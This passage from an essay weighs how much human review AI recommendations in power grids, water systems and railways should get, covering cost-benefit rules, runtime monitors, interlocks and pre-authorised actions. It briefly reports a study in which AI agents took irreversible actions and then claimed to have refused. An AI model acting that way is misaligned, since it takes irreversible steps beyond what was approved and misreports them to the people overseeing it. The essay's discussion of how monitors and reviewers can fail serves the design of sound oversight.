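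The dispatcher's error counts as irreversible if ten lost minutes are a lasting harm. Passengers cannot get the minutes back, but most will have forgotten them by the next day. Taken literally, the definition would put this error in the same category as Flint. To be usable, the definition needs a threshold for how large a loss must be to count, and that threshold cannot be found by calculating reversibility.

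## The argument for stricter review where errors cannot be undone

Reversibility should be only one of the factors that determine how much review a recommendation gets before anyone acts on it. A city should check a change of water source more carefully than a railway checks a train order, even though an error in either can be permanent. The argument for giving reversibility weight has five premises.

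1. Some recommendations will be wrong.
2. Prior review costs time and attention, and reviewers reject some good advice.
3. Where operators can undo an error in time, monitoring after the fact can replace prior review.
4. Where they cannot, nothing that happens afterwards can replace it.
5. People can judge in advance whether they will be able to undo an error.

On this argument, review before an action should be stricter when the action is harder to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a similar principle for AI agents, calling for human decisions "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action", because nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions.

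Few people dispute that some advice is wrong or that review is burdensome. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the burden of oversight can remove the reason for using an agent. An example from Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, illustrates the premises about what operators can do after an error. At seven in the morning, an operator sees two forecast problems. An incident in one area at about nine would overload some lines, but three remedies would still work after it happened, so the operator can wait for a better forecast. In the other area, an incident may come at half past eight, and the only remedy has to start beforehand, which leaves a couple of minutes to decide. An operator who misjudges the first area can still apply a remedy at nine, but one who misjudges the second has no remedy left once the incident happens.

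If an AI system asks for approval after it has already taken an irreversible step, the request is "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Nothing can prevent the harm later, but a reviewer may not be able to prevent it beforehand either. A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones only adds delay. The argument also needs the premise that reviewers catch enough errors to justify the delay and other burdens of review, and whether this holds depends on the numbers.

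### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Let c be the cost of the review, including any delay. B is the benefit of following a good recommendation, and L is the loss from following a bad one, after operators have corrected what they can. Both B and L are relative to what would happen if nobody acted. The average results are:

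without review: (1 − p)·B − p·L

with review: (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − h)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that review is worthwhile if:

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. The right side is what the review costs, plus the average benefit lost when the reviewer turns down good advice.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used the rates of misses and false alarms to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposed using potential losses to decide which figures a person should check when software reads financial documents, but did not test this rule on data.

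The table applies the test to two recommendations, using invented figures.

| | Line switching | Change of water source |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of errors caught, h | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of good advice rejected, f | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss after correction, L | €11,250 | €200 million |
| Cost of review, c | €200 | €100,000 |
| Benefit of good advice, B | €1,000 | €5 million |
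| Loss prevented, p·h·L | €135 | €2.4 million |
| Total cost of reviewing, c + (1 − p)·f·B | €249 | €345,000 |
| Is review worthwhile? | No | Yes |

Reversibility affects L. Suppose that correcting a bad switching decision takes a quarter of an hour of redispatch, which costs about €1,250 at the price in the earlier grid example, and that one time in a hundred the correction comes too late and a failure costs €1 million. Then L is 1,250 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = €11,250. If corrections came too late more than about 2 percent of the time, L would exceed €20,750 and review would become worthwhile. The operators in the earlier timing example missed the recovery window in 23 percent of cases, well above that threshold, so somebody should check the recommendation before they act on it. With the other figures held constant, the rule therefore supports stricter review as errors become harder to reverse.

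The reviewer's quality matters even where an error costs little. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the textbook version of the test, in which the reviewer is perfect and review is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds c/L. For line switching, c/L is 200/11,250, or 1.8 percent, which is below the 2 percent error rate, so a perfect reviewer would be worth having. The reviewer in the table is not worth having, because they miss four errors in ten and reject some good advice.

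A reviewer who knows the error rate can apply this reasoning directly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as a reviewer of drafts written by AI. The model was told that each error it missed would waste 10 hours, and a full check took 27 minutes, so checking everything saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. When the model was given the true rate, it almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched close to the break-even point. Control room operators seldom have a reliable figure for p, which may also differ between kinds of recommendation.

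If h is 0.05 instead of 0.6, reviewing the change of water source prevents an average loss of only €200,000 and still costs €345,000. The decision is as dangerous and irreversible as before, but with these figures the review costs more than it saves if the reviewer catches fewer than about 9 percent of errors. The utility then needs another safeguard. It could pump the new water through a rig of old pipes for several months and measure the lead, try the change in one district, or set safe limits on how corrosive the water may be and have separate equipment enforce them.

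Experiments are needed to determine whether real reviewers are closer to 0.6 or to 0.05. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends planting known errors among the recommendations and counting both how many the reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. The second count is needed because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every planted error. In the line-switching example, such a reviewer would prevent €225 of losses but forgo €980 of benefits per recommendation.

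Reviewers may reject good advice much more than 5 percent of the time. In an air traffic control experiment that did not involve AI, researchers showed controllers replays of their own earlier solutions, presented as automated advice. The controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 23.8 percent, according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*. A follow-up with 14 controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, found that ten handled the same conflict consistently on all four occasions, by at least one measure. The other four varied, so changes of mind may explain some of the rejections. Using 23.8 percent in the rule raises the cost of reviewing the line switch to €433 and that of reviewing the water source to about €1.27 million, but changes neither answer. The 23.8 percent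 figure probably overstates the loss, because the controllers could replace the advice with another workable solution.

When reviewers cannot check every recommendation, they should start with those where review is expected to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this minimises the total cost and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. It also shows that handing a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases.

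Utilities also have to decide how long a review should take. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, the chance that an error escapes falls exponentially with the reviewing time r:

average cost = θ·r + K·π·e^(−κr)

Here θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work in the queue. K is the loss if an error escapes, π is the probability that the draft contains one, and κ is the rate at which checking finds errors. Total cost is lowest when the review lasts r = ln(κKπ/θ)/κ minutes, or zero if that is negative. If ten minutes of checking halves the chance that an error escapes, each doubling of the loss justifies ten more minutes, and a thousandfold increase justifies about 100 more. Review time should therefore grow much more slowly than the loss. Some errors, such as a false breaker position that appears on every screen,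 will survive any amount of checking.

### What a delay is worth

A review also postpones the decision, and the delay is valuable in itself when the decision is irreversible. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed how it arises in decisions such as whether to develop a natural area.

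Suppose an AI planning tool recommends closing an old power station. Closing it would save €10 million a year for two years, but there is a 30 percent chance that demand will rise, in which case not having the station would cost €50 million. The closure would be permanent. The utility will know by the end of the first year whether demand is going to rise.

| Choice | Calculation (€ million) | Average result |
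|---|---|---|
| Close now | 2 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Never close | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then close only if demand will not rise | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

Waiting is better than closing now or never closing because it avoids the €50 million loss, even though the utility gives up the first year's savings. A conventional analysis would compare only closing now with never closing, and would recommend closing now.

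Irreversibility alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile. If the utility learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth no more than never closing. If the chance of a rise in demand were below 25 percent, closing at once would be better even if the utility could learn by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that being able to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime, and that the information has value only because the decision maker can still act on it. The same conditions apply to prior review, so a pause helps if the decision can wait and the reviewer can find out something new. A reviewer who only rereads the same screen at the end of a long shift is unlikely to gain much from the pause.

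Economists have measured option value in two ways, and the choice affects how much a utility should pay for a delay. If the power station has to stay open for the first year, learning about demand is worth €7 million, because the best plan without it would be worth nothing. But closing at once was already worth €5 million, so being able to wait adds only €2 million. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they measure different things, and the decision whether to wait depends on the smaller figure.

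It is unclear how much option value matters in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* found few estimates of its size, and describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A utility with a poor estimate of L will probably gain more by improving that estimate than by calculating the value of waiting.

### Objections to the premises

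Monitoring cannot easily replace prior review when errors develop slowly. Operators may correct a wrong breaker position within minutes, but corrosion and contamination can go on for months before anyone measures them, as happened in Flint, where no AI was involved. Marot and colleagues report that the consequences of grid operations are also often poorly monitored, which deprives operators of feedback they could learn from. The definition of a reversible error partly answers this objection, because it excludes errors that operators cannot detect within the recovery window. But operators may wrongly believe that they would detect an error in time. In the line-switching example, a utility that thinks 1 percent of corrections come too late will skip the review, which is a mistake if the true figure is 3 percent.

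Reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. The water tank in the earlier example needs a reserve of at least 400 cubic metres to last until its pumps restart. Suppose the reserve starts at 600 and an optimiser lowers it by 25 cubic metres a day to save electricity. Operators could easily reverse any one reduction with extra pumping, so none would seem to need prior review. By the ninth day the reserve is 375 cubic metres, and if the pumps fail, it will run out before the operators can restart them.

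*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military AI, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for such problems. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the AI system has to stop and ask for new authorisation when the total reaches a limit. This would work for actions that each do a little permanent damage, but it would miss the tank, because every reduction scores 0 and the total stays at 0. The utility needs a limit on the reserve itself, with a review when the level gets close to 400 cubic metres.

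Doing nothing can be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that happens during a delay. The rule can take this into account because B includes any harm that good advice would prevent. If a correct switching recommendation would prevent a failure costing €100,000, then rejecting 5 percent of good advice costs an average of €4,900. The review itself costs another €200, so L would have to exceed €425,000 for the review to pay, compared with €20,750 before. A utility that sends every irreversible action to a reviewer without considering the harm a rejection could cause will be too cautious in emergencies. In the fastest emergencies, the harm may occur before the review is finished.

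The argument's weakest premise is probably that people can judge in advance whether an action can be undone. Some software already depends on this premise. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which people supervise AI agents on computer tasks. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system requires the user's approval for the first group but not for the last. For the middle group, which includes clicking a button, a language model determines whether the user needs to approve.

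AI systems can be bad at this kind of judgement. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, found cases in which agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An AI system that judges whether its own recommendation is reversible may also repeat the mistake that made the recommendation wrong. For example, if its network model has the wrong reactance for a line, it may misjudge both the effect of opening a circuit and whether the circuit can be closed again.

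People disagree about these judgements as well. Sufi's ratings of software tools were stricter than the project's draft in 67 cases and more lenient in six. Waghmare and Sufi also found that the draft differed from the tool makers' own labels for 118 of 481 tools. One of their experiments shows why a fixed label can be wrong. The draft classed saving a set of changes in the version-control program Git as reversible. The standard undo command normally worked, but it did not fully restore the earlier state when a merge of two versions was pending.

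Whether switching off a power line can be undone also depends on the state of the grid. In Italy's 2003 blackout, which did not involve AI, operators could not reconnect a line because the phase angle across it was too large. It therefore makes little sense to label line switching permanently as reversible. When a utility simulates an action, it could also simulate undoing it, using the current state of the grid and several plausible failures. It could treat unclassifiable actions as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does by default.

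### Oversight by severity alone

A simpler principle would have people review whatever could do the most harm. Sharma and Pursiainen come close to this view. They would require human approval for high-consequence decisions in critical infrastructure because mistakes there may do major physical, social or environmental harm. They also consider factors such as response time and the operator's workload.

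There is a good case for basing review on how severe an error could be. Engineers often know the worst damage a failure can do, while the chance of recovery depends on who is on shift, whether the phones work and what else has gone wrong. Reviewing by severity also avoids relying on a reversal that may fail. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility should not replace severity as a criterion, since an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

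The principle goes wrong when a potentially severe error is very likely to be corrected, as does reversibility alone when a trivial error is permanent. The table compares both with the rule, using the same values of p and h as before.

| Recommendation | Loss if uncorrected | Correction too late | By severity | By reversibility | By the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train order | €500 | Always | No review | Review | No review |
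| Line switching | €1 million | 1 in 100 | Review | No review | No review |
| Change of water source | €200 million | Always | Review | Review | Review |

Reviewing the train order would prevent an average loss of €6, and almost any review costs more than that.

Severity also does not indicate where a reviewer can help. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of an AI system's answers to review when there was time to review only a fifth of them. Ranking by the risk of error and ranking by the expected benefit of review found nearly the same number of wrong answers. But the available procedure could repair only about 43 of those found by risk, compared with about 102 of those found by expected benefit. The repairs followed fixed rules rather than human judgement, so the numbers do not transfer to a control room. Ranking by reversibility has a similar problem, because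 a reviewer may have no means of checking an irreversible decision.

### Oversight by proven reliability

Another possibility is to review everything at first and relax the review as evidence of the AI system's reliability accumulates. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes how to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. The Singapore Consensus also allows approval requirements to be relaxed once agents have proved reliable. This approach is attractive because it bases the amount of review on evidence about p, the error rate, instead of on somebody's guess about what operators could undo. It also gives the utility a reason to keep good records.

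The difficulty is the amount of evidence it takes. If an AI system makes N independent recommendations without an error, the highest error rate ε that is consistent with this record at confidence 1 − δ is given by:

(1 − ε)^N = δ

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this formula to decide when an AI agent may act unattended. In the line-switching example, review stops being worthwhile once p is below about 3.7 percent, and 80 recommendations without an error would show with 95 percent confidence that p is that low. A busy grid might produce that many in weeks. For the change of water source, p has to be below about 0.29 percent. Showing that would take roughly 1,030 changes without an error, and most cities change their water source less than once in a generation.

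Even a long record can mislead. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that if people reviewed the recommendations before they took effect, the absence of failures may be evidence about the reviewers rather than the AI. Mistakes on the same equipment also tend to be related, so N recommendations may contain less information than the formula assumes. Lonkar argues that any change to the model, its inputs or its thresholds produces a new version that has to qualify again, which could restart the count several times a year.

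The two principles can work together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would require human approval for irreversible actions until the controls on them have been shown to work in the field. When actions are frequent and operators can undo them, the utility can build a record quickly and tolerate occasional failures. It could not collect enough real decisions to build such a record for rare and irreversible actions, so it would have to rely on simulations and physical trials.

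### Human approval of everything

The most cautious principle is to have a person approve every recommendation. Nobody then has to judge in advance which actions are reversible, so a dangerous action cannot skip review because someone misclassified it. It is also clear who made each decision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) attributes the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, at a time when they were not very reliable, to people checking their output before it took effect. Developers also cannot list every way in which a flexible AI agent might fail, which is a reason to have someone watch even routine steps.

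The main objection to stricter review is that people stop paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they are approving. They add that people who depend on automation gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it, an effect the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Approving recommendations may not preserve those skills, because it gives operators little practice in working out solutions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried requests make reviews worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than agreement.

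The rule shows how expensive this could be. Suppose one team reviews a thousand recommendations like the line switch and one like the change of water source. Each routine review costs €114 more than it saves, or €114,000 in total. If the routine work also tires the team enough to lower its chance of catching an error in the water-source decision from 0.6 to 0.3, the average loss rises by a further €1.2 million, so most of the added loss comes from the one decision that everybody agrees deserves a review.

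Human oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink in which the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented. To keep approval from becoming a bottleneck, the paper suggests holding back only the steps that depend on a pending decision. A utility could do this with a long switching plan if it first checked that the remaining steps were safe on their own.

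However, reviewing only what operators can't undo may not reduce the number of approval requests by much. Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate based on reversibility to 1,209 recorded runs of AI agents doing harmless computer tasks. It would have required approval 1,904 times. A cruder gate, which distinguished only between reading and writing data, would have required it 1,895 times. The reduction in a control room depends on how many AI recommendations operators could reverse within the recovery window, and a utility can count those before it adopts the principle.

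## Decisions too fast for a person to review

A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can finish before the action is due. When an action cannot wait that long, the remaining option is to monitor it afterward, which works only if operators can detect and undo an error within the recovery window. These two conditions give four cases.

| | The action can wait for a review | The action cannot wait |
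|---|---|---|
| Operators can undo an error in time | Switching a line to save money: review if it is worth the cost | Using a battery to steady the frequency: act, then correct |
| Operators cannot undo it in time | Changing a city's water source: review first | Disconnecting a short-circuited line: neither works |

When a transmission line short-circuits, the current can reach ten times its normal value, and nearby generators may fall out of step with the grid within a few tenths of a second. Nobody can study the problem and approve disconnecting the line in that time. Disconnecting a line by mistake can also do lasting harm, because it may start a blackout.

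Some decisions have to be made quickly only because someone left them late. Marot and colleagues point out that switching a line is quick, while starting a power station can take a few hours. A utility that discovers at noon that it needs more generation by one o'clock has only the quick remedies left. Better planning would give people time to review some of the decisions that are now too fast for them, but not all.

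### Überlingen, 2002: opposite orders

A mid-air collision over southern Germany on 1 July 2002 is strong evidence that a person should not always have the last word, even when an error would be permanent. A Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

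Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that follows fixed rules, and AI played no part in the accident. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft about once a second and divides their distance by their closing speed to estimate the time left. At the aircraft's altitude, it issues a warning when about 48 seconds remain and an instruction when about 35 remain. The instructions are paired so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

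BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend; TCAS instructs them to climb and the Boeing to descend |
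| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew confirms it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. By the time they collided, the Boeing and the Tupolev had each descended about 1,100 feet. Part of the Boeing's descent came after a TCAS instruction to descend faster.

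The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly apart, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was ahead to their right when it was coming from the left. He was working alone because the company had for years let one controller rest during quiet nights. The guidance on TCAS helps explain the crew's choice. BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation website, says the pilot's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control.

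According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American rules already gave TCAS precedence, and that two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001. According to the BFU passages quoted by FlightGlobal, the only procedure after a TCAS instruction is to follow it, even if that means departing from the controller's orders. The main reason is that TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so if one crew obeys it and the other obeys somebody else, both aircraft may go the same way.

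Pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves and may refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft. The ICAO rule only stops them from weighing the instruction against the controller's opinion. One accident does not show that machines generally make better decisions in emergencies. TCAS has a narrow task, fresher data than the controller's radar and only a few possible answers, all of which people could study for years before relying on them. People also had time to think when they made the ICAO rule.

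### What people approve in advance

People oversee fast decisions by approving safe limits that no command may cross, tests that the system must pass, and fallback rules for when something goes wrong. One review covers every later decision of the same kind, so a utility can spend weeks on it. But a mistake in a limit also affects every decision it covers, and may go unnoticed until the limit is needed.

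*LC-Opt* (2025) describes a simulated test environment for programs that control liquid cooling in data centres. It proposes training a program in simulation, adding guardrails against breaking temperature or power limits, and then testing it on real control hardware. The program would next run in "shadow mode", calculating decisions from live data while the existing system stayed in charge, before controlling a small, non-critical part of a real installation under supervision. Shadow mode carries little risk because nobody carries out the program's decisions, but this also means it can't show how the equipment would have responded to them.

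Three kinds of mechanism then enforce what people have approved: devices that block or disconnect, monitors that hand control to a simpler system, and lists of permitted actions.

### Protection relays and railway interlocking

A protection relay measures the current or voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a breaker when the reading crosses a setting. It needs no command from the control room. One common type of relay acts sooner the larger the current, following a standard curve:

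t = k × 0.14 / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the delay in seconds, I is the measured current, and Iₛ and k are settings that engineers choose. With k = 0.1, the relay waits 3.8 seconds when I is 1.2 times Iₛ, 1 second when it is twice Iₛ and 0.3 seconds when it is ten times Iₛ. Engineers choose k for each relay so that the one nearest a fault acts first and disconnects as few customers as possible. People make all their decisions about a fault before it occurs, when they choose these settings.

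Other devices block a command instead of issuing one. During Italy's 2003 blackout, which did not involve AI, such a device kept operators from reconnecting a line. It would have blocked the same command from an AI system. On a railway, a dispatcher or a dispatching program requests a route from the interlocking. The interlocking checks that the track ahead is empty, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are in the right position and that no other train has a conflicting route. If so, it locks the points, clears the signal and holds the route until the train has passed. If any check fails, the signal stays red.

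These checks depend on the state of the track, not on who sent the request. A railway can therefore try out an AI dispatcher without trusting it to prevent collisions. In the grades of automation that Marot and colleagues cite from public transport, automatic protection comes before any automation of the driving. The lowest grade is manual operation without automatic protection, and the next is manual operation with it.

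Automatic safeguards do not block a harmful command that stays within their limits. An interlocking, for example, will let a slow freight train go ahead of an express. In the earlier grid example, no relay would block the command to open circuit A while a storm approached circuit B, because both remaining routes would stay within their limits. If lightning then disconnected B, the direct line would be overloaded until its own relay disconnected it, which would protect the line as intended but cut the city's last connection to the north.

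### Spain and Portugal, 2025: 24 seconds

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, though AI was not the cause. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, presents the findings of a 49-member official investigation. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of weaknesses, mostly in how the grid controlled its voltage, rather than to a single root cause.

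Power lines that carry little load push the voltage up. Generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high, can counteract this by absorbing reactive power. Generators disconnect automatically if the voltage gets high enough to damage them. When one disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and another may disconnect too.

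| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The first significant swings in voltage begin |
| 12:32 | Operators have connected about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
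| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three large losses came to about 2,000 MW, or 8 percent of the demand that Spain then lost. The connections abroad were lost 24 seconds after the first of them. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports from the same investigation that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Some of the delay before the collapse occurred because Spanish operators connected the reactors by hand, and they could not connect the remaining ones in time. They had disconnected some earlier because the voltage was low. The French and Spanish grid companies had also followed an agreed procedure to calm oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. The procedure worked, but it raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range. Each step was allowed, but some helped bring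 the grid closer to collapse.

Automation also failed. Both countries have systems that automatically disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid. These acted as planned, but they are designed for a shortage of generation, and ENTSO-E reports that they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

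The most important decisions were probably made earlier. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, which left little margin before generators disconnected, while Portugal's limit was 420. Many protection settings did not follow the requirements or did not suit the system as a whole. Most renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage. Engineers and regulators could have reviewed these arrangements at any time in the preceding years, but 24 seconds was too short for anyone to do so. Replacing manual switching with a faster system would have helped only if that system had the right settings.

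### A monitor with a simple backup

Relays and interlocking guard against dangers that engineers can describe with a few readings. A neural network that continuously adjusts pumps or valves is harder to safeguard because commands that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. The Simplex architecture addresses this by pairing the complex controller with a simple, verified one. A runtime monitor checks the system as it operates and selects which controller to use.

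In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proven correct. The computer can easily check whether a list is in order, so it uses the fast program's answer if that answer arrives on time and passes the check. Otherwise it uses the slow program's answer, so the result is correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

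In physical control, there is often no way to check whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check something easier, namely whether the system would still be stable afterwards. If a command might lead to instability, the monitor rejects it, and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt". In a typical design:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor estimates where the system could be by the next check if the command goes ahead.
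3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command takes effect.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the system is safely away from the boundary.

The water tank from the earlier example shows how to set the boundary. The tank loses 20 cubic metres a minute, and its pumps take 20 minutes to restart. An AI optimiser decides when to run them, and the simple controller can only switch them on. If the monitor checks every 5 minutes and the level reading may be 30 cubic metres too high, it must act when the reserve above the safe minimum falls to:

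20 × (20 + 5) + 30 = 530 cubic metres

A full tank has a reserve of 600 and the boundary is 530, so the optimiser can use only 70 to save electricity. Checking every minute would lower the boundary to 450 and let the optimiser use 150 at the same level of safety. The utility should return control to the optimiser at a level above the boundary, such as 580 when the boundary is 530, or the two controllers may keep taking over from each other.

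Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller does not have to fly as well as the normal one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems with learned controllers, where the verified controller only needs to keep or restore safety.

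Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the arrangement to neural networks in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They ran the network and the safety functions on one chip but isolated them to keep a fault or cyberattack on the network's side from reaching the monitor. They tested the system on two machines. The first was a pendulum balancing upright on a rotating arm, for which they could calculate the region where the simple controller would recover. The second was a small rover, for which they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles, because equations rarely cover every unsafe situation a vehicle may meet. In both tests, the fallback prevented failures caused by the network. These were laboratory machines, and a national grid has far more possible states.

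The guarantee also depends on which faults the engineers considered. If a main bursts and the tank loses 40 cubic metres a minute, a reserve of 530 cubic metres lasts about 13 minutes, but the pumps still need 20 minutes. The tank would run dry even though the monitor switched at the planned level. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on the method, since safe switching requires knowing the conditions from which the backup can still recover.

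A monitor may also fail together with the system it watches. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing among the things a safety case has to examine. The effect can be large. Let p be the chance that the complex controller makes a dangerous error, q the chance that the monitor misses an independent error, and β the share of errors that also blind the monitor, for instance because both read the same faulty sensor. The chance of an unguarded error is:

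p × (β + (1 − β) × q)

If two systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that both err is 1 in a million. If 5 percent of errors affect both systems, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, some fifty times higher. Buying a second copy of the same software does not help, because both copies have the same faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience in the nuclear industry, where such shared faults were the main concern with digital controls and the established defence was to use different designs.

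Finally, an automated system needs a safe fallback. A train can usually stop, but a power grid can't, and a simple controller that froze every setting would leave an overloaded line overloaded. Official guidance on AI in operational technology also calls for failsafe arrangements, but someone still has to work out the safe state for each piece of equipment.

### Actions authorised in advance

The third mechanism gives an AI system permission to act alone, but only in ways that people have listed. A useful entry on the list specifies the trigger, the permitted action, its maximum size and the point at which an operator has to take over. For the grid in the earlier example, it might read:

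*If the southern line carries more than 550 MW for two minutes, the system may shift up to 100 MW of generation from north to south. It may do this twice. Any further shift needs an operator's approval.*

Since 60 percent of the power travels through the substation, each full shift takes 60 MW off the southern line. The entry also limits the cost of a mistake. If a false reading triggers both shifts, the utility pays for 200 MW of unnecessary redispatch, or €12,000 an hour at the earlier price of €60 per megawatt-hour, until somebody notices. Because the hourly cost is capped, the utility may not need to know how often the AI is wrong.

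The ceiling covers only the effects that people thought of. For example, shifting 200 MW might overload a different line that was out of service for repairs when the engineers wrote the entry, even though the system stayed within its bounds. An expiry date helps because someone then has to review the entry. It also helps to have a rule that suspends the permission whenever the network differs from the one the engineers studied.

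Lists of pre-authorised actions also fail when a sensible action is used in an unexpected situation. For example, power grids automatically disconnect customers when the frequency drops, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe. This involves no AI, but it is authorised in advance. In April 2025, customers in Spain and Portugal were disconnected as authorised, but this was the wrong remedy.

A list written for one system will not show what happens when many systems act together. If ten companies each allow their software to shift 100 MW and all ten respond to the same forecast, the grid has to absorb a 1,000 MW shift at once. ENTSO-E describes a comparable effect without AI in Spain, where some generators could change their output with no limit on speed, and these changes sometimes disturbed the voltage about as much as switching a power line on or off. Limiting the speed of change or the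 total change across companies would have addressed this, but no single owner has the information to set the limit on the total.

### Data-centre cooling, from advice to control

The best-documented move from advice to pre-authorised control took place in the cooling systems of Google's data centres. In July 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Google (2016) reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

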